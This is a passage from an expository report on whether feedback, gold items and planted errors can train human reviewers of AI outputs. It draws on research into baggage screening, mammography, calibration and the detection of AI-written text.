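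The results on learning give the most reason to doubt that outcomes alone will train reviewers. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last rounds of practice in studies that gave people a chance to learn, and grouped the studies by the type of feedback people received. They call process feedback "cognitive feedback". Task information shows the judge how the cues actually relate to the facts.

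| Feedback | Achievement at the start | Average gain | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 | 10 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.44 | 0.15 | 99 |
| Cognitive feedback | 0.34 | 0.21 | 25 |
| Task information | 0.23 | 0.29 | 33 |

The raw gains are misleading because groups that started lower had more room to improve. After allowing for starting level and other differences between the studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback helped. Task information raised the part of performance that depends on the judge, the product of matching and consistency, by roughly 0.1. It had no significant effect on achievement itself in the same kind of analysis, so even this result is uncertain.

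Earlier studies that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found that learning the outcome after each judgment helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones, where it may even hinder learning. It can hinder because good replies sometimes turn out badly and bad ones turn out well, so a person who revises the rule after each surprise will keep abandoning sound rules. The same plausibly happens to reviewers, at least where the outcome is as ambiguous as a patient's recovery. Feedback is much less noisy when a test simply shows that a program fails on an empty file.

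These experiments were also short. People made about 103 practice judgments on average, just over half a day's work for a rater who handles 200 items a day, and there was some sign that more practice brought larger gains. The way the results were pooled is also open to criticism. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies and 1,151 people, argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and for the crude division of judgments into two categories. Such flaws can distort comparisons between groups of studies, including the comparison of feedback types.

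If reviewers learn more from task information than from the outcomes of their judgments, a developer doesn't need to uncover every outcome. It could have specialists check a few thousand outputs thoroughly, work out which features go with faults, and tell all its reviewers. Reviewers might learn that replies about pain often omit a dangerous cause, or that long answers are no more accurate than short ones. The specialists would still have to determine which outputs in the sample were faulty, and repeat the work when a new model made different mistakes.

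## How other professions with scarce outcomes have fared

Other professions faced the problem of hidden outcomes long before AI developers did. Airport baggage screeners, radiologists who read mammograms, psychotherapists and financial auditors judge many cases but seldom find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are a useful contrast because they find out every day.

| Profession | The fact in question | When it becomes known | Who learns it | Added feedback |
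|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screener | Does the bag hold a weapon? | At once if an officer opens the bag, otherwise usually never | The checkpoint team | Artificial threats |
| Radiologist | Does the woman have breast cancer? | Within weeks if she has further tests, otherwise months or years later | The clinic that treats her | Audits, test sets |
| Psychotherapist | Does the patient get better and stay better? | Months or years later | The patient | Questionnaires during treatment |
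| Financial auditor | Do customers owe the sums in the books? | Within weeks, when they confirm or pay | The audit team | None needed |
| Financial auditor | Is there fraud? | Years later or never | Whoever uncovers it | Little or none |
| Weather forecaster | How warm or wet was it? | The next day | Everyone | None needed |

In several of these jobs, someone eventually learns whether a judgment was right but has no particular reason to tell the person who made it.

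### Why people miss what is rare

Baggage screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images, and almost every bag is harmless. Psychologists call the share of images that contain a target the prevalence, which is equivalent to the base rate of faults in review work. When prevalence falls, people miss a larger share of the targets, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the first experiment on this effect by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. With realistic images of baggage, volunteers missed 20% at a prevalence of 50% and 46% at a prevalence of 2%.

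Training does not stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found this effect in people who had just qualified as screeners. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners worked through five sets of images, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. They detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting exceedingly rare items.

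Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, offers two possible explanations. People might become worse at telling targets from harmless objects. d′ measures this ability as the distance between the average target and the average harmless object, in units of the noise in people's impressions. Alternatively, people might raise their threshold, which is the amount of evidence they need before they say yes.

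The threshold at which a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes depends on what share of the AI outputs are faulty. Suppose that the reviewer's impressions of faulty and sound outputs follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart (a d′ of 2). If half the outputs are faulty, the best threshold is midway between the two averages. If the share of faulty outputs is p, the best threshold is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ standard deviations above that midpoint. At 10% faulty, this is ln(9)/2, or about 1.1 standard deviations.

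| Threshold, with 100 faulty outputs in 1,000 | Faults missed | Sound outputs flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 16 | 143 | 159 |
| Raised by 1.1 | 54 | 16 | 70 |

The reviewer makes fewer than half as many mistakes by raising the threshold, but misses more than half the faults. The reviewer's discrimination is the same in both rows. The low-prevalence effect can therefore be a sensible response to rarity for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it can be dangerous where a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm.

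The evidence mostly suggests that people miss rare targets because they raise their threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a target prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. People demanded much more evidence when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.8), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ either.

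The same meta-analysis found that the shift in threshold was larger by about 0.97 in studies where people learned after every image whether they had been right than in studies without feedback. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to train reviewers with prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people come to expect nothing. A rater who judged 200 replies a day, two of them faulty, would get up to 198 such confirmations.

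This does not refute Kahneman and Klein, since prompt and unequivocal feedback did teach people how rare the targets were. But learning that faults are rare is different from learning to recognise them, and knowing they are rare can make a reviewer miss more of them.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison is largely between studies, which differ in other ways too. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that some unimpressive results were never published, and fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Some direct experiments do support the effect, however. When people searched for cancerous blood cells, feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report rare ones, while without feedback, rarity had no significant effect on how readily they reported them. Summary feedback after each block of images showed no reliable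 effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

People who get no feedback can drift in the opposite direction. In experiments where people sorted items into categories one at a time, they widened a category as its members became rarer. Raters of chatbot replies also sort items one at a time, so without feedback they might start treating trivial faults as serious when a model improves, and complain as often as before. In more realistic search tasks, though, withholding feedback has usually only removed people's reluctance to report a target.

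*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a 2026 article, instead attributes missed targets to people's thoughts drifting from the task, which it says happens more often when targets are rare. If that is right, shorter shifts might help a reviewer more than any message about accuracy.

### Artificial threats

Real weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so many airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was artificial. Screeners therefore see more threats and get feedback that they would otherwise hardly ever receive. Airports also record each screener's hit rate, the share of artificial threats detected. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must take remedial training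 and pass a test before they return to work. Artificial threats are much like gold items, except that all of them are "faulty". The hit rate does not measure false alarms, so a screener could achieve a high one by stopping almost every bag.

It is less clear that inserted targets make people better at finding real ones. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to counter the low-prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback raised detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms.

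*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a version closer to the airports' system. Students looked for a letter T among slightly deformed Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and showed the students afterwards where each extra T had been. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms did not increase. This looks better than the earlier result, although false alarms were so rare in this simple task (about 1%) that a small increase would have been hard to see.

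A second experiment, with 160 students, is more relevant to reviewers because it had two possible targets, a T and an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. When one letter appeared in only a fifth of the extra displays, they improved a little on it. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they did not inspect more of each display. Overall they found 76% of targets, compared with 68% without the extra displays.

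Wolfe's group had found a similar limit when they mixed common, rarer and very rare targets so that half of all images contained a target. People missed 11% of the common targets but 52% of the very rare ones. A developer that fills its gold items with easily planted errors, such as wrong dates, may therefore get raters who catch those errors but still miss other kinds. To train raters to catch dangerous omissions like the one in the reply about the sore calf, the developer would need to include such omissions in the gold items.

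A fourth experiment suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. In the students' task, the extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. The earlier scheme of ten gold items a day, half of them faulty, raised the share of faulty outputs only from 10% to 12%. That many gold items are enough to measure a rater over time, but probably too few to change how often the rater expects to see a fault. To do both, a developer would have to plant many more faults, and raters would spend a good part of the day on them.

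Planted targets also have to look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from the system at a European airport. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The share was 8% for threats placed in bags and 65% for those placed among loose items in trays.

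Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the artificial threats. If they recognised some of them by their flaws, the hit rate overstates how well they would detect a real weapon. "Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance" mentions miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95%. The two figures come from different tests, so artificiality can't be assumed to explain the gap, but a high score on planted items doesn't guarantee that screeners will detect real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that screeners who search for the projection system's flaws may stop searching for weapons. They would still get positive feedback for each artificial threat they found this way.

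Even a compulsory system depends on someone collecting the results. The US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) make sure airport staff submitted complete threat image projection results to its national database. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

Practice away from the checkpoint has had more encouraging results. At two airports, screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week on a computer program that adapted to each person's weaknesses. Their detection improved greatly over three to six months, especially for home-made bombs. They had found these much harder to detect than guns, but eventually detected both equally well. The training was close to deliberate practice as Ericsson described it.

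### Missed cancers

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have a similar task, but they look for tumours instead of weapons. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Trained radiologists show the low-prevalence effect too.

Radiologists' natural feedback is also selective, but it leaves out different cases from those missing in AI review. If a radiologist flags a mammogram, the woman returns for more images and perhaps a biopsy, and within weeks a doctor knows whether the suspicion was right. If the radiologist passes it, doctors find a missed tumour only when the woman develops symptoms or attends a later screening. So radiologists can learn about their false alarms if the clinic tells them, unlike reviewers whose developer discards flagged outputs.

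A screening programme can give radiologists feedback on their misses by matching its records with later diagnoses and retrieving the old images. A later tumour does not prove an earlier mistake, because it may have grown since the screening. Someone has to decide whether it was visible on the old mammogram, already knowing where to look. After a complaint, a reviewer of AI outputs also has to judge whether the fault was noticeable at the time, when it now seems obvious to everyone.

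Radiologists have few cancers to learn from in any case. A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about 17 cancers. Some studies have found that radiologists miss as many as 30% of cancers, which would mean about five a year. With so few misses, an annual audit can't show whether a good result reflects skill or luck. It might reveal a gross problem, or be useful if a programme pooled the results of many radiologists.

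Test sets of old mammograms with known outcomes let radiologists get feedback immediately. A programme can include enough cancers that a radiologist reads more of them in an afternoon than in a year of screening, and the radiologist can repeat the type of case that caused trouble. But because cancers are more common in the test set than in the clinic, people probably apply a lower threshold for reporting one, so they will detect a larger share of tumours on the test than at work. The test can show whether a radiologist is able to recognise a tumour, but it is a poor guide to how many that radiologist misses in routine screening. The same applies to a qualifying exam for raters in which half the answers are wrong.

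Inserting known cases into routine reading would test readers in conditions closer to their actual work. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues note that this double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect in some experiments but not others, and that it may be prohibitively expensive.

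An audit's emphasis also matters. In one mammography experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, summaries after each block of images exaggerated how many cancers people had missed. They became too ready to report cancer, which reversed the usual effect of rarity. Other researchers have improved detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets in images that contained none. A developer could presumably make raters more suspicious in the same way, but the raters would learn nothing about faults and would stop believing the feedback once they discovered the deception. Even accurate reports may push people towards flagging everything if they mention only misses. Reporting false alarms as well would let reviewers see how many more they raise when they are more cautious.

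### Patients, accounts and the weather

Therapists, like reviewers who approve a chatbot's advice, work with outcomes that have many causes. Patients who stop coming may have recovered or given up, and those who recover might have done so without treatment. Clinics can ask patients to fill in a short questionnaire regularly and show the therapist the results. The therapist can then see when a patient is getting worse, while there is still time to respond, but not whether a different approach would have worked better.

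Most of the older evidence on clinicians concerns their predictions, which are easier to score. Kahneman and Klein recount that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in 1954, and that simple formulas also beat people, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost all of them. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians neglected base rates when they discussed individual cases. That is the opposite of the mistake made by people in the search experiments, whose feedback repeatedly showed them how rare the targets were. Predicting what patients will do is a different skill from helping them, so this evidence doesn't show that therapists fail to get better at helping patients.

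Financial auditors are a standard example of fractionated expertise because they get good feedback on some tasks and poor feedback on others. If a company's books say that a customer owes it money, the auditor can write to the customer, whose reply settles the matter, usually within weeks. Fraud may surface years later, if at all, when the company collapses or an employee speaks up. After approving accounts, auditors usually hear nothing, whether or not the accounts were fraudulent.

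Financial auditors are reportedly good at assessing sums owed but much weaker at detecting fraud. This fits the theory that expertise requires feedback, but Kahneman and Klein's source is a personal communication from Shanteau, so the claim deserves less weight than a measured result. Even if it is correct, it would not prove that feedback causes the difference. People who commit fraud try to remove the signs of it, so auditors may have few valid cues to learn. Much of their apparent skill with sums owed may also consist of checking, which needs less practice than judgment does.

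Weather forecasters have the advantage that their forecasts don't affect the weather. Instruments record whether it rained, so forecasters find out by the next morning if they wrongly predicted either a dry day or a wet one. Someone who makes one forecast a day gets 365 results a year. Forecasters can also check their calibration. If they gave a 30% chance of rain on 100 days, it should have rained on about 30 of them.

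Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and ordinary rain than hail. Hail is rare and local, and it can fall where nobody records it, so forecasters get poorer feedback on it. The early signs of hail may also be less reliable. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a profession with excellent feedback overall can still perform worse where outcomes are rare.

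An AI developer could reproduce part of the weather forecasters' arrangement by asking reviewers to state the chance that each output is faulty and having specialists check a random sample. Reviewers would learn the outcomes of fewer cases than forecasters do, because having a specialist check an output costs more than measuring the weather.

### Faults that change with the model

What these professions learn tends to stay true, because tumours and kitchen knives look much the same from year to year. The researchers who identified signs of infection in newborn babies could confirm their findings with nurses at a second hospital and turn them into a training program that spread widely. The European airport in the study of artificial threats had used each threat at least 29 times in a year, and about 376 times on average, which was enough to calculate how often screeners missed each one.

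A developer has less time to build such a collection before a new model makes different mistakes. Gold items based on the old mistakes would then train reviewers to look for the wrong thing. The experiments with two letters suggest that this training would do little to help them detect the new mistakes.

Developers may add to the problem if they train the next model to avoid the faults that reviewers flagged, because the remaining faults will increasingly be ones that reviewers do not notice. Smugglers and fraudsters also adapt to the people looking for them, whereas tumours do not adapt to radiologists, so financial fraud, where the feedback is worst, may be a closer comparison than cancer.

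The difference is one of degree, since some of what a reviewer needs to know does not depend on the model. A blood clot is a possible cause of calf pain whichever chatbot answers the question, and an unsafe way of handling passwords is unsafe in code from any source. Reviewers can still learn from examples of these faults, even if their frequency and wording change.

Developers can also build tests from real errors, which airports can't do because real bombs in luggage are too rare. Before releasing a new model, a developer can generate thousands of outputs and pay specialists to find the faulty ones. Gold items made from those outputs would contain the model's own mistakes in its own style, so raters couldn't recognise them by signs of artificial insertion.

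## Experiments that tell people whether they judged correctly

Gold items can train reviewers only if people judge better after being told the right answers. The lens model studies gave little support for that assumption, but the newest is from 2006, before chatbots could write a convincing paragraph. Several recent experiments are closer to what reviewers do.

### Telling a person's writing from a machine's

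Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 native speakers of Czech with an average age of 24. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue the openings of 672 Czech texts, ranging from fiction to blogs, in the same style. Participants saw about 100 words of the AI's continuation beside about 100 words of the author's own, and said which passage a person had written. Each participant judged 17 pairs. One group learned the right answer after each pair, while the other got no feedback until the end.

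The group with feedback chose correctly in 65.1% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the group without it and 50% expected from guessing. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% from one pair to the next with feedback but showed no clear trend without it. Several people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, which would rarely happen by chance. They had probably settled on a bad rule and had no reason to drop it.

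The most damaging rule, which participants tended to follow, was that the more readable passage was the human one. Before naming the author, they said which passage was easier to read, and they picked the AI's about 70% of the time. Someone who always attributed the less readable passage to a person would therefore have been right about 70% of the time, more often than the group that received feedback.

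Feedback weakened participants' assumption that the more readable passage was the human one, but did not reverse it. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when participants found the human passage more readable as when they found the AI's more readable. With feedback, they were still more than three times as high. Seventeen pairs may be too few to reverse the assumption.

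Participants also expected AI to write stiffly. Without feedback, they did better when the AI's passage was more formal than the author's, relied more on nouns than on verbs, or was more tightly connected. They did worse when GPT-4o imitated casual prose, which it can do well. These features had no significant effect on accuracy in the group with feedback.

People rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, and the average was almost the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3). But without feedback, people were more often wrong when they felt more confident, and at the highest rating they were right less than half the time. Feedback removed this pattern. People who got feedback were somewhat more often right when they felt more confident, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The evidence that the two groups' trends differ is stronger, because the difference is about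 three times its standard error.

Milička and colleagues never tested the trained group without feedback, so their experiment can't show how long the learning lasted. The task also made learning easier because every pair contained one AI passage, so participants learned something about both kinds of writing from every answer. A rater who sees one faulty reply in a hundred learns far less from the same number of judgments.

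Authorship is also unusually easy to verify. The researchers had generated half the passages themselves, so their software could give an indisputable answer immediately and at no cost. The quality of a medical reply is much harder to establish, because even two specialists may disagree. A developer can be as certain about quality only when it plants the fault itself. The Czech experiment therefore shows that people can learn from feedback about text when the feedback is nearly perfect, but those conditions are very different from ordinary review work.

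### Better judgments and better-calibrated confidence

Feedback could help reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones (discrimination) or match their confidence to their accuracy (calibration), and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a reviewer claims to be 90% sure of every verdict, but only 70% of the verdicts are right. The reviewer could become perfectly calibrated by claiming to be 70% sure, without catching any more faults. The reviewer could also become calibrated without changing the stated confidence, by learning to recognise more faults until 90% of the verdicts were right.

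Confidence can also become more informative while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the rater said "90%" for the easier half of the replies and "50%" for the harder half, and was right that often in each half. Overall accuracy would still be 70%, but the developer would now know which replies to send to a specialist.

An experiment with medical images separated these possibilities. For *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 novices online to judge images of white blood cells. Some images showed blasts, immature cells that indicate cancer when there are too many of them. Participants first studied 40 labelled examples. They then judged 100 images, giving the probability that each cell was a blast before seeing the true answer. For the next 100 images, they saw an AI classifier's prediction after each judgment instead of the true answer.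 Finally, they judged 180 images without feedback.

The classifier was right about 94% of the time. The three groups of 100 people differed only in how they saw its predictions. One group saw its original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy justified. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, which were usually close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

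Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. The researchers measured calibration error as the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often the cells really were blasts. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, the error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means a typical gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, from roughly 70%, and the researchers found no evidence that the gains differed between groups.

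At first, almost half of people's answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, which is far more certainty than their accuracy justified. Hegeman and colleagues described the error with an equation that relates the stated probability x to the actual probability P:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α · ln(x/(1 − x)) + β

If α is 1 and β is 0, stated and actual probabilities match. An α below 1 means people's answers are too extreme. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore β, which was small, cells that people called 95% likely to be blasts were blasts about 70% of the time at the start and about 83% at the end.

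These people had learned to be less sure in general, but apparently not which cells to be less sure about. After Hegeman and colleagues corrected everyone's answers for overall overconfidence, the cautious group's judgments were no more informative than those of the group that saw only "blast" or "non-blast". So the cautious probabilities would help an overconfident reviewer be less sure overall, but not choose which outputs to check again.

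### How feedback can help in one experiment and fail in another

Hegeman and colleagues state that outcome feedback does not improve calibration, citing a 1994 study by Joseph Baranski and William Petrusic and a 2025 study by Matthew Martin and David Mandel. Judging by its title, the 2025 study tested feedback from a scoring rule, which rewards or penalises people according to how confident they were, so its results may apply less to feedback that only gives the outcome. The blood-cell experiment is consistent with the claim, since two of its three groups were about as overconfident after 100 true answers and 100 predictions from a very accurate classifier as they were before. However, it does not test the claim directly, because everyone in it received true answers for the first 100 images.

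This seems to contradict the Czech result, but the two experiments measured different things.

| | Milička and colleagues | Hegeman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two passages did a person write? | How likely is this cell to be a blast? |
| Typical error at the start | Taking readable text for human | Giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100% |
| Measure of confidence | A rating from 1 to 7 | A probability |
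| Who received true answers | One of two groups | Everyone, in the first phase |
| Main improvement | More correct answers, fewer confident errors | Less extreme probabilities in one group |

The Czech experiment could not measure calibration in the strict sense, because a confidence rating of 6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular probability. It showed that feedback raised accuracy and that high confidence was no longer a sign of error once people received feedback. Average confidence was about the same with and without feedback, so feedback does not seem to have made people more modest.

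Single outcomes also expose some starting errors more easily than others. Someone who always takes the more readable passage for the human one will be wrong on about 12 of 17 pairs, and each mistake is evidence against that belief. A single outcome can't reveal overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated person who says "95%" should be wrong once in every 20 such judgments. Overconfidence becomes apparent only when someone counts the errors and finds six in 20 judgments instead of one.

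Few people keep such a count in their heads, so the usual calibration training, as Hegeman and colleagues describe it, has combined expert instruction with personal feedback. That feedback often can't begin until a person has made 100 or more judgments. A rater who gets ten gold items a day would make 100 judgments in two working weeks. The developer could then show the rater a table of how often they were right at each level of confidence. This is a form of process feedback, and it is close to what weather forecasters can work out for themselves.

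A developer can also correct overconfidence without training the raters. Once it has estimated α and β from cases with known answers, it can convert each rater's stated probabilities into more accurate ones. The classifier in the blood-cell experiment learned from human judgments that researchers had corrected this way. No formula can correct poor discrimination, because if a rater gives faulty and sound replies the same probability, there is no information to separate them. For a developer that wants to find faults, discrimination is therefore the skill most worth training, although calibration still matters whenever raters decide for themselves which replies to look up.

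Seeing confident AI output might even make reviewers' calibration worse. Hegeman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who made decisions with an AI's help shifted their confidence towards the AI's, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident. In their own experiment, the well-calibrated classifier did not make people more extreme, but it gave them no example of doubt to follow. Some developers let raters see an AI system's verdict before they give their own. These developers would do well to check how the system's certainty affects the raters' certainty.

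### When feedback makes people perform worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 66% of those who got none. But performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons, and the researchers concluded that random variation between samples could not explain this.

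Kluger and DeNisi later reported that news of failure and news of success did not differ in their average effects. They found no evidence that, as managers might suspect, criticism does the harm and praise does the good.

Their definition of feedback covered any information that people received about how well they had done a task, so a monthly sales figure and a corrected diagnosis could both count. The result means that a developer can't assume raters would improve if told the truth about their verdicts, but the definition is too broad to conclude that a third of them would get worse. One possible source of harm appeared in the search experiments, where constant confirmation that nothing was there made people more reluctant to report rare targets.

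A developer could test whether feedback improves raters' judgment by giving it to half of them, chosen at random, and later comparing both halves on gold items without feedback. Suppose feedback would raise the share of faults that raters catch from 60% to 70%. That difference would be twice its standard error if each half judged about 180 faulty gold items. Forty raters, twenty in each half, would take nine working days if each judged one such item a day, or somewhat longer in practice because raters differ in ability. That is little work for a large rating operation, and the developer could also check whether false alarms had risen.

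### Whether using chatbots can replace feedback

Some people seem to become expert at recognising AI text without an instructor. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Five of them, who often used chatbots for writing and editing, judged 300 articles, half of them written by AI. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article. On the first 60 articles, the five individually detected 92.7% of the AI articles on average and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI.

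Four other people, who never used chatbots or used them only for other purposes, did no better than chance on the same 60 articles. They detected 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled just over half of the human ones as AI. Yet their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.39. Like the Czech participants, they had plausible but false rules. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also thought that people wrote more grammatically than AI, when the reverse was true.

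Russell and colleagues told none of the participants which verdicts were wrong, so the experts must have already had their skill. Their own use of chatbots is a likely source. An editor who asks a chatbot for drafts every week reads hundreds of passages that she knows a chatbot wrote. This is more like studying labelled examples than getting outcome feedback, because she doesn't guess the author before learning the answer. Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested several kinds of brief training in spotting AI text, in which only training with examples had a significant effect.

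But frequent chatbot use alone can't explain the result, because only one of the first five recruits did well. Russell and colleagues then tried ten more people who often used chatbots and had edited AI text, and gave them five articles that had fooled most of the first recruits. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those five scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. So most of the ten fell short despite having the right experience, although a five-article test will reject some able people by chance. Choosing the experts by their scores on the first 60 articles also inflates those scores, but as a group they did about as well on the other 240, which weren't used to choose them.

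The experts might be people who pay close attention to prose, since most of them worked as editors, writers or proofreaders. But three of the four who failed also worked with text, including a writer and a copywriter who also tutored, which suggests that the profession alone isn't enough. Nine people are too few to separate the effects of profession, talent and use.

Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised its writing, with or without feedback. The two findings are compatible if what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. The Czech questionnaire asked only about frequency, so a student who edited AI drafts and one who asked for recipes could give the same answer. One of the unsuccessful American recruits used three models daily, but worked in finance and operations. The results may also differ because full articles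 contain many more cues than 100-word passages.

People who use chatbots always know that a chatbot wrote the answer, but they rarely find out whether the answer was good. Someone who asks about a sore calf and accepts the answer learns how chatbots write about sore calves, but not whether this answer failed to mention a possible blood clot. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code learns more, because the program may fail. Raters hired because they use chatbots a lot could therefore be skilled at finding some kinds of fault but have only their familiarity with chatbot writing to rely on for others.

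### Finding faults in an AI's verdicts

An experiment on AI-written assessments came closer to testing whether experienced people notice faults. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten such criteria, first alone and then with the system's scores and explanations. For the second round, the researchers secretly replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones at least two points from the originals. They warned participants that the system could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores had been changed.

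The experts said how much they agreed with each score. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. Given a planted error and a correct score chosen at random, the experts would agree less with the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

On the bell-curve model that researchers use for baggage screening, the two rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1. Experts with the same ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones could have caught about 73% of the errors by being more suspicious, but they would also have rejected 30% of the correct scores. A developer that trained its reviewers and then looked only at how many faults they caught could easily mistake greater suspicion for greater ability.

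The experiment made errors easier to find than they would be at work. The researchers analysed only 26 planted errors that an expert could verify from the video, and left out those that required outside knowledge or on which expert opinion was unclear. They had also tampered with 34 of the 120 scores, so errors were common. If errors had been rarer, the experts would probably have caught a smaller share of them. However, the correct scores were one researcher's judgment, and that researcher had seen the system's comments. The experts did about as well at picking out the planted errors when Dong and colleagues replaced those scores with various averages of the experts' own first scores.

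The experts changed their own scores only 17% of the time when the system was right and 21% of the time when it was wrong. Dong and colleagues conclude that noticing an error does not necessarily lead to a revision. That is true, but the low rate for planted errors may partly reflect good judgment, because an expert whose first score was right had no reason to change it after seeing a wrong score from the system.

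A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, contained an unplanned mistake. It placed the copying of DNA in the stage called prophase I, although the copying happens earlier. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough to judge. The AI system detected the error. The narrator had stated it plainly, but only someone who knew the biology could recognize it as wrong. The experts had not learned this from years of teaching, and they would not have learned it from scoring more videos unless somebody had pointed out the mistake.

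Dong and colleagues do not report telling the experts which scores were wrong, so the experiment measures how well such experts detect errors, but not whether they can learn to detect more. Testing this would require revealing the planted errors to some of the experts and then testing everyone on new videos, preferably with kinds of error absent from the training.

### How long learned cues last

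The article study also offers some evidence on whether learned cues still work when the model changes. Russell and colleagues tested the same five experts on text from GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, which came out during the study.

The experts' majority verdict was right on all 60 articles in the Claude set and on 59 of the 60 in the first o1-pro set. Four of the five had never used Claude, and three of those four detected at least 96.7% of its articles, slightly more than the one expert who had used it. Models from different companies therefore shared at least some signs of AI writing. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also mentioned subtler signs, such as dull, predictable writing and invented quotations in which every speaker sounded alike.

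Individual experts were less reliable. One editor relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overused. When the AI articles came from Claude, this editor detected 80% of them, down from 97%, and mistook 30% of the human articles for AI, up from none. A copyeditor who had detected between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in earlier sets detected only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro. The copyeditor took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

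The researchers then tried to remove the cues. They paid the experts to list the signs they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide, and instructed o1-pro to write articles that avoided everything in it. The majority verdict was still right on all 60 articles in that set, but the experts became less confident, and one of them wrongly labeled 23% of the human articles as AI-generated. The copyeditor, who had received no feedback on the previous set, relied on informality even more and detected none of the AI articles.

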